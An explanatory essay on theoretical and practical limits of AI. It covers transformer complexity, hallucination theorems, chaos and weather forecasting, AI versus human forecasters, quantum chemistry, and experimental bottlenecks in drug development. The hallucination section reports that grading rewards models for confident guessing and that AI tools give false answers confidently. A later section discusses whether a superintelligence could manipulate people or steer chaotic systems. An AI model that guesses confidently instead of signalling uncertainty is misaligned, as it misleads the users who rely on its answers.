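A transformer represents each input token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers, around a hundred in some large models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, and the chip can work on all the tokens in parallel. The last layer's output determines the next token. The model therefore runs the same number of sequential steps for every token it produces, whether the question is easy or hard.

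In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out which problems this excludes by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen in order. They proved that circuits of constant depth can reproduce a transformer's calculation, however long the input. These circuits include threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, which lies inside P. The proof assumes that the model's numbers have few digits relative to the length of the input, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far more digits than anyone could use in practice.

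Suppose five different coins lie under five cups, and someone rearranges the cups n times. Finding where the coins end up means composing n permutations, which a person can do by following one rearrangement at a time. Complexity theorists widely believe that no constant-depth circuit can do it for every n. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer immediately will fail once the list of rearrangements is long enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on this and other problems that seem to need many sequential steps. Models that answered immediately needed a huge number of layers or failed.

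The theoretical failure may appear only on very long lists, though. A model could combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a million rearrangements to one in 20 rounds. A hundred layers might be enough for any list that fits in a prompt, if training found this method.

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One that Li and colleagues tested is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeat n times. Nobody knows a general way to avoid doing the squarings in order. But a problem can be easier than it looks. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do long division, for example, even though it seems to require working out one digit at a time.

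Like arguments from NP-completeness, the result depends on an unproven assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P. The result also concerns exact answers to sufficiently large problems. Most importantly, Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do whenever they write more than one token.

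### Writing out the steps

A model can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers. In the cup puzzle, it could write down where the coins are after each rearrangement, so each line depends only on the previous line and the latest rearrangement. Li and colleagues found that this let models with only a few layers solve the sequential problems. They also proved that T intermediate steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates.

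Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much the number of steps matters. For an input of n tokens, their results are roughly these:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup puzzle |
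| About n² | Whether a path of one-way links joins two points in a network |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position. It then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

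This construction uses an idealized form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a newer proof, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought is unlimited. All these proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

Writing a token for every step of an algorithm takes a lot of computation. At about 2 FLOP per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 200 billion FLOP to write one token. An algorithm with a billion steps would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, while an ordinary processor could run it in about a second. The text would also be a thousand times too long for a model that can read a million tokens at once. A model that can run programs avoids nearly all of this computation by writing a few hundred tokens of code, running the billion steps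 on the processor, and reading the result.

Some theorems give a minimum length for the chain of thought. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* considers a function applied to its own output many times over. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer needs at least about this many steps:

√(n / (H × d × p))

Here n is the number of possible inputs to the function, H is the number of attention units in the layer, d is the length of each token's list of numbers, and p is the number of bits per number. With 100 units, lists of 10,000 numbers and 16 bits per number, the denominator is 16 million. If we ignore a constant factor, the theorem requires more than one step only if the prompt defines a function with over 16 million possible inputs.

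### "Hallucination Stations"

A much-discussed paper claims that language models face a low ceiling even when they work as agents. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue as follows:

1. A model processes a prompt of N tokens in about N² × d operations.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. A theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 guarantees that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.
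3. A model given such a task will fail, or give the right answer only by accident.
4. Checking an answer often takes as much work as finding it, so a second model can't reliably check the first.

Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told Wired that there is "no way" AI agents "can be reliable". Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* makes the slightly weaker claim that bigger models and agents that check one another raise the ceiling but can't remove it.

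The operation count covers a single pass through the model, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model at about 109 billion operations for any prompt of 17 tokens, or 6.4 billion per token. If it then wrote 10,000 tokens, it would do at least 64 trillion more operations.

One of their examples also fails. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ steps by the usual method, which they say exceeds what a model can do. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their formula the model does at least 4n⁴ × d operations, far more than n³. The theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns doesn't support their example, because it shows that some problems need more time but not that matrix multiplication is one of them.

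Matrix multiplication is also a counterexample to the claim about checking. One can test whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B by multiplying a random column of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and comparing the result with C times the same column. This takes about 3n² multiplications and exposes a wrong C at least half the time. The chance that twenty such tests all miss an error is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the usual method takes a billion.

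Sikka and Sikka's traveling salesman example is better, since proving that a route is the shortest can be very hard for any checker, human or machine. But their estimate of the work excludes the shortcuts that have let researchers solve cases with tens of thousands of cities.

They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each step still uses the same limited operation. The results on chain of thought contradict this, because enough limited steps can together perform any polynomial-time computation. They also argue that developers allow too few tokens for hard problems, which is often true. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or more than a million, and few models could write them all out, though a program of about a dozen lines could print the whole list.

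Vishal Sikka accepts this. According to Futurism, he told Wired that components built around a language model can overcome the limitations of a "pure LLM". His theorem is therefore a claim about a technology limit that applies to models that must answer quickly and without tools. Financial Express raises a more practical concern, that a model may not detect when a task is too complex and so may never use the calculator. Developers can measure how often that happens, but they can't predict it from complexity theory.

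### Why models make things up

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Some claim to have proved that hallucinations are unavoidable, but their proofs rest on very different assumptions.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use a method like Turing's. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and count any other output as a hallucination. They number all polynomial-time models, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. Then they define the correct answer to question i as something other than what model i outputs, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question i instead differs from the outputs of all models up to number i, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

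In the proof, the correct answers are chosen after the models' answers are known. The proof shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it does not show that a model must be wrong about anything people want to know in the actual world. It would apply equally to a person whose thinking a computer could reproduce.

A model can also fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, it would fail on infinitely many, and its users might never notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this case in reply to such proofs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the original argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but that conclusion does not follow from the argument.

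Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, "I don't know" counts as wrong whenever the correct answer is something else, so a model can't avoid the theorem's conclusion by saying it. Otherwise, a model could do so by saying "I don't know" every time, but it would be useless.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a more informative result. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. They assume that the training data contains no errors and that the model is calibrated, meaning that it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. With at least 99 percent probability, and under a further assumption that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

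hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how often the next document will contain a new fact. I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, published this estimate in 1953. A calibrated model has to produce new statements about that often, but it can't tell which are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false.

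For example, suppose a million documents contain 500,000 facts that appear only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. When a perfectly calibrated model generates statements of this kind, it would hallucinate at least about 49 percent of the time (0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007). *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, points out that under weaker assumptions the error term grows with the amount of data. With enough documents, that version of the bound no longer rules out any hallucination rate.

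Kalai and Vempala deny that their result makes hallucination inevitable. It gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in facts that the data repeats, such as the titles of well-known articles. A model can also avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know", but ordinary text seldom does this, so a model that does it often is no longer calibrated in their sense. Developers similarly give up some calibration when they train a model further to reduce false statements.

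*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), whose authors include OpenAI researchers, argues that if a model generated only valid statements, someone could use it to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Where telling them apart is hard, the usual training objectives therefore lead to errors, even if the training data has none. The analysis covers models that reason at length or search for documents. In one example, three popular chatbots each gave a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

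The same work blames grading for the persistence of such guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right gains p points on average by guessing, so it should always guess, even at a stranger's birthday. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. This remedy requires models to estimate their own confidence, and Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers used a model's own probabilities or answers to detect its hallucinations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools might be hallucinating less but still gave false answers in confident language.

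### What the rest of the system can add

A limit on a model limits the whole system only if nothing else in the system can make up for it. *The Deterministic Horizon* proves limits on what further training can do for a finished model. It also gives the example of a 12-step chain of reasoning about regulations, with a 3 percent chance of error at each step. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct 0.97^12, or 69 percent, of the time. If a checker catches every error and lets the model retry a failed step once, the chance of error at each step falls to 0.03², or 0.09 percent, and the chain is correct 99 percent of the time.

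Formal mathematics has checkers that are almost this good. In a system such as DeepMind's AlphaProof, a model proposes a proof in a formal language and a separate program checks every step. The model can be wrong thousands of times, because the system accepts only proofs that pass. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Sikka and Sikka cite AlphaGeometry2, a related system for geometry, as one way to reduce the limitations they describe.

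None of the theorems conflicts with what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026, including the record that OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra on research-level problems. The fixed-depth result doesn't apply to a model that reasons at length, and the hallucination theorems don't rule out a system that discards its bad answers. Such a system still can't solve the halting problem, because no computer can, however many components it has.

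Many tasks have no reliable checker. Financial Express describes a hypothetical agent that reviews thousands of contracts, reaches one too complex for it, and produces an answer that looks correct. A program can confirm that a quoted clause appears in the contract, but not that the agent has found every clause that matters. A company that uses such an agent has to pay people to check its work or accept its error rate.

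## Prediction and simulation of complex systems

Forecasts, unlike contract reviews, can be reliably checked against what eventually happens. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes, but they may still run into a limit. In some systems, details too small to measure grow until they determine the outcome. In others, scientists know the equations, but solving them takes more computing power than they have.

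### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states grow apart exponentially. If an error in measuring the starting state grows as e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, a forecast remains useful for a time

t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

A forecast of a chaotic system is useful until its error exceeds the tolerance, the largest error the user can accept. The error doubles every ln 2/λ, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, so measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times. Suppose each bounce of a pinball multiplies the uncertainty in its position by ten. Someone who knew the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, 10^-10 meters, could be wrong by 10 centimeters after nine bounces.

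According to this formula, precise enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a finite time, however small the measurement error. If errors grow faster in small eddies and then spread to the clouds and storms that contain them, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

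In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error needs a time T to spread from one size of eddy to the next size up, twice as wide. Observing eddies half as wide adds 0.63T to the forecast, halving the width again adds 0.40T, and so on. Even with perfect instruments, the total is at most

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

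According to *The real butterfly effect*, Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" to mean this finite barrier, not just sensitivity to small errors. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that his simpler 1963 model can't show the barrier because its equations leave out how motions of different sizes affect one another.

The barrier would be a theoretical limit, but it depends on how the air's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection, which is that theory and observation favor a different division from the one Lorenz emphasized at the scale of whole weather systems. With that division, errors spread at about the same rate at every size, so each halving adds the same amount of forecast time and the total has no ceiling. The atmosphere seems to follow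 Lorenz's pattern only below a few hundred kilometers. In practice, errors in large-scale features may matter more than the smallest eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that these larger errors may often limit forecasts of storms.

### Weather

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Errors in some current models double in about one day, so measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 3.3 days. Later studies with more realistic models put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

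Machine learning has improved forecasts within this range. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. A year later, DeepMind's GenCast beat the center's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, on 97 percent of 1,320 measures at up to 15 days. The center began using its own AI model for daily forecasts in February 2025, alongside the physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures. Google said WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, beat its predecessor on nearly every variable at up to 15 days.

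Vonich and Hakim question the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Using GraphCast, a neural network weather model, they searched for starting states that would have produced accurate forecasts of the weather in 2020. For each of 732 start times, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and worked backward through the network to adjust the starting state, repeating the process many times. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error on average, and every one improved by at least 77 percent. In 61 longer and more precise runs, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

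Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. A chaotic model is also easy to fit in hindsight, since a tiny change at the start can correct a large error later. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into a second model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of the adjustment must therefore compensate for GraphCast's mistakes.

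Vonich and Hakim still think the best explanation is that the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least this long, and that small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly. The version of GraphCast they used can't test this directly, because it divides the world into squares about 110 kilometers wide, which is too coarse to represent individual clouds. Their work gives a reason to doubt that two weeks is a theoretical limit, but they don't yet have a way to find the right starting state in advance.

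Forecasters can also look further ahead by predicting in less detail. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports limited skill in forecasting one- or two-week weather averages four to six weeks ahead. Climate forecasts can extend over decades because, as *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) points out, slow changes in ocean, land and ice drive long-term trends.

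### Steering instead of forecasting

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the agent. The paper considers a machine with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. The machine can't measure anything with perfect precision, and quantum uncertainty guarantees small errors that a chaotic system will amplify. A more intelligent agent could forecast the statistics of such a system, as climate scientists do, but even those statistics can change unpredictably.

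Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so some human behavior may be impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. Chaos could also make it much harder to copy a brain in software, because a simplified model of each neuron might not be accurate enough. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether chaos in neurons has much effect on what a person does.

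Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* mostly accepted that chaos limits prediction but denied that this limits power very much. People deal with weather by building roofs as well as by forecasting, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is easy to control. A capable machine could likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting anything chaotic. One commenter imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion exceptionally able people thinking at 100 times normal speed, which couldn't forecast next month's weather but would still be far more capable than humanity.

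Another commenter argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because small pushes have large effects. NASA did this in the 1980s, when it redirected an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using little fuel. Engineers timed small burns so that the gravity of the Earth and Moon caused most of the change in course. They could do this because they knew the spacecraft's path well and could keep correcting it.

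Steering the weather would be much harder. Lorenz (1972) observed in his talk *Predictability* that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap. An agent trying to cause a tornado would have to know about all the other disturbances, or keep measuring the weather and pushing it. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic of the steering argument pointed out that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Rivals with faster feedback can also cancel the agent's pushes.

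The same reasoning weakens the claim about manipulation. A salesperson can't predict a conversation word for word, but can adjust after every reply. Chaos is a much smaller obstacle for an agent that can observe the results and adjust than for a plan that must run for months without correction, where it is a serious one.

### People and societies

Social outcomes can be hard to predict even in systems not known to be chaotic. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades, material hardship and eviction, for 15-year-olds in about 4,200 American families. They had almost 13,000 variables describing each family from the child's birth to age nine.

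The organizers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so most teams made poor predictions for the same children.

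This is strong evidence that better algorithms would not have helped much with that data, but it doesn't show that the outcomes were unpredictable. The teams had only about 2,000 examples to learn from, and a questionnaire given at age nine can't record what happens to a child at 13.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the accuracy of forecasts of public events is also limited, because chance causes much of the error, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

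### AI against human forecasters

The gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters nearly closed in 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table combines Metaculus's results with those in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means that the professionals did better.

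| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference was not statistically significant in either season of 2026. The professionals still did better in individual rankings, and four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

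Other competitions have had similar results. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, though the humans among them were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

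Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they normally work in teams and update often. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for the autumn. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because the professionals there answer the same questions as the bots in the same season.

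Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In one earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the price they had been given, after correcting for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

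These equal scores are consistent with two explanations. The best forecasters may have reached a true limit, where they have extracted nearly everything that public information reveals and only chance remains. Or they may all rely on the same news and prices, and miss the same things.

Some evidence suggests that the ceiling is higher. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 elections on the day before the vote. The superforecasters had an average error score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). But the 16 races were all part of one national election, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The score also assumes a result in Alaska that was still uncertain. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company,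 lists faults that developers could fix, such as systems that can't open some web pages.

Earlier research on people also suggests that apparent limits on prediction can be exceeded. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. Someone who looked only at the ordinary forecasters might have set the limit far too low.

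The 2026 data show that the limit on the accuracy of short-range forecasts is at least as high as the accuracy of the best people today, but not how much higher it might be. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, since parity isn't meaningful outperformance. It will be harder to defend if the bots keep improving at the rate they did between 2025 and 2026.

Nearly all this evidence concerns events a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Someone choosing between policies needs answers to those questions. Forecasts over decades are even harder to assess, because researchers would have to wait decades to score them.

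### Simulating electrons

Exact calculation can be impossible even when the laws are completely known. Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes at least roughly as much computation as they perform themselves. Simulating electrons exactly on an ordinary computer seems even harder, requiring far more computation than a small piece of matter could ever perform if used as a computer.

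The Schrödinger equation governs nearly all of chemistry. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, because each electron affects all the others. If a computer divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, N electrons have K^(3N) arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons, so with only ten points per dimension, the computer would have to store 10^84 numbers, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

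Chemists avoid this by approximating. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), works with the density of electrons at each point, so the same grid needs only 1,000 numbers. In principle the density determines the lowest energy exactly, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one part of that energy, so practical methods use approximate formulas. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that, under standard assumptions, even a quantum computer could not compute this part efficiently in every case.

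A material's band gap shows what these approximations cost. The gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the color of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. A simple version of DFT called LDA takes time proportional to about N³, but can get the gap wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method called GW takes about N⁴. If 100 electrons take a minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW, larger calculations on the same machine would take:

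| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW calculations can be off by more than 1 percent. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, a full GW calculation was off by about 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

A small error in the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react causes a large error in the predicted reaction rate, because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier. Chemists consider a calculation very accurate if its error is within one kilocalorie per mole, but at room temperature an error of that size changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five. A real sample also contains impurities and defects, and a calculation cannot account for them unless someone has measured them.

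These computing requirements are a problem for the idea that a superintelligence could design a new material or molecular machine by thought alone and have it work the first time. A design with several untested stages would need each calculation to be accurate enough for the next, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that a practical method exists. But the exponential growth in computation applies to exact solutions by brute force. A designer can choose materials whose properties are easy to calculate, or use a rough method to discard 90 percent of the candidates and a more accurate one on the rest, then make and test the few that remain. Quantum computers may eventually help too, since the number of qubits they need to represent a wavefunction grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

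### Proteins and learned shortcuts

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case in which a machine found a shortcut. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain could take 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. Computer scientists showed in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in simplified models, but this did not rule out a practical program for predicting protein structures.

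DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures accurately in 2020. In a blind test against structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom. It was trained on about 170,000 known structures and does not solve the Schrödinger equation. It also compares related proteins from different species, because parts of the chain that change together during evolution often touch. The proof that protein folding is computationally hard covers every possible chain, but natural proteins have evolved to fold quickly and reliably.

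Learned interatomic potentials provide a similar shortcut for simulating materials. Researchers run many DFT calculations, then train a neural network to predict the energy and the force on each atom directly from the atoms' positions. The computing time needed to run the network grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2020 one team used this method to simulate 100 million atoms. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. They said that networks trained on it could be 10,000 times faster than DFT.

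A network trained only on DFT calculations reproduces DFT's errors. Developers can reduce these errors by training on more accurate calculations for small molecules, as Microsoft did in 2025 with Skala, a learned replacement for the approximate part of DFT. Microsoft reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. An error of that size can still make a predicted reaction rate wrong by a factor of five, and Skala's accuracy on small molecules may not extend to large molecules or solids.

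AlphaFold's success is therefore strong evidence that an exponential worst case doesn't make a problem impossible in practice, but weaker evidence that a machine could design anything without experiments. Its training data came from decades of laboratory work, and a chemist who has the correct shape of a new protein still doesn't know how strongly it will bind to its target or whether it will work inside a cell. No comparable data exists for a kind of material that nobody has made, so someone has to make samples and measure them.

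## Experiments that take time in the physical world

Much of the time spent making and measuring a sample goes to physical processes rather than thinking. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, a patient in a one-year trial takes the drug for a year, and a chip factory takes several years to build. A faster thinker can shorten the gaps between such steps and perhaps find a plan that needs fewer of them, but can't speed up the steps themselves.

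### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered how much such delays would slow a very capable AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei thinks extra intelligence would similarly bring little benefit wherever something else is scarce. He lists five things that could limit progress:

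- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
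- **Physical laws.** Examples are the speed of light and the Landauer limit.

He considers only the physical laws absolute. He expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the other limits, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after such an AI exists. He estimates that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries could come ten times as often if there were more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could work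 on them at the same time.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. A thousand years in ten and 100 years in one are both 100 times the normal rate, but ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, and one year leaves time for very few.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

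1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years to find a molecule and test it in the laboratory and seven for clinical trials and approval. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the drug would take 7.5 years, making development 1.6 times as fast overall. If AI cut the first part to nothing, the drug would still take seven years, making development only about 1.7 times as fast. Developing the drug ten times as fast would mean fitting everything, including the trials, into 1.2 years.

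The law limits only how soon a drug arrives, so many drugs could arrive together. If an AI designed 1,000 drugs at once, they could all enter trials, given enough hospitals and volunteers. But researchers often need the results of one trial to design the next drug, and seven-year trials leave time for only one full round in a decade.

Companies can shorten the seven years by overlapping the phases of a trial, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did. They don't usually do this because most drugs fail, and waiting for early results lets them avoid paying for later phases of a drug that has already failed. Amodei says regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have needed only about two. The virus was spreading so quickly that differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers appeared within months, which wouldn't happen with a slow disease.

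Better drug candidates reduce the number of attempts needed to find one that works. A company that tests candidates one after another needs ten attempts on average if one in ten works, but only two if half of them work. The company could also test 20 candidates at once, which at the one-in-ten rate gives an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one works. That figure assumes the failures are independent, but 20 drugs aimed at the same wrong protein would all fail.

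A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is

16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.5 needs 64. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A smaller trial can recruit its patients sooner, but it takes just as long to see what a year of treatment does.

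Surrogate measures can save more time. Doctors might measure lung capacity after 12 weeks instead of waiting years to see who survives. But the surrogate may improve while the patients get worse. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. In a large trial, more people died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Researchers therefore need slow trials to check a surrogate before they can rely on it, although one set of trials may be enough for many similar drugs.

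### The most advanced drugs in 2026

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval of the drugs that people describe as AI-designed. It is the Japanese company Takeda's daily pill for psoriasis, a skin disease. Takeda says that about 70 percent of patients in two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it also beat an approved rival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

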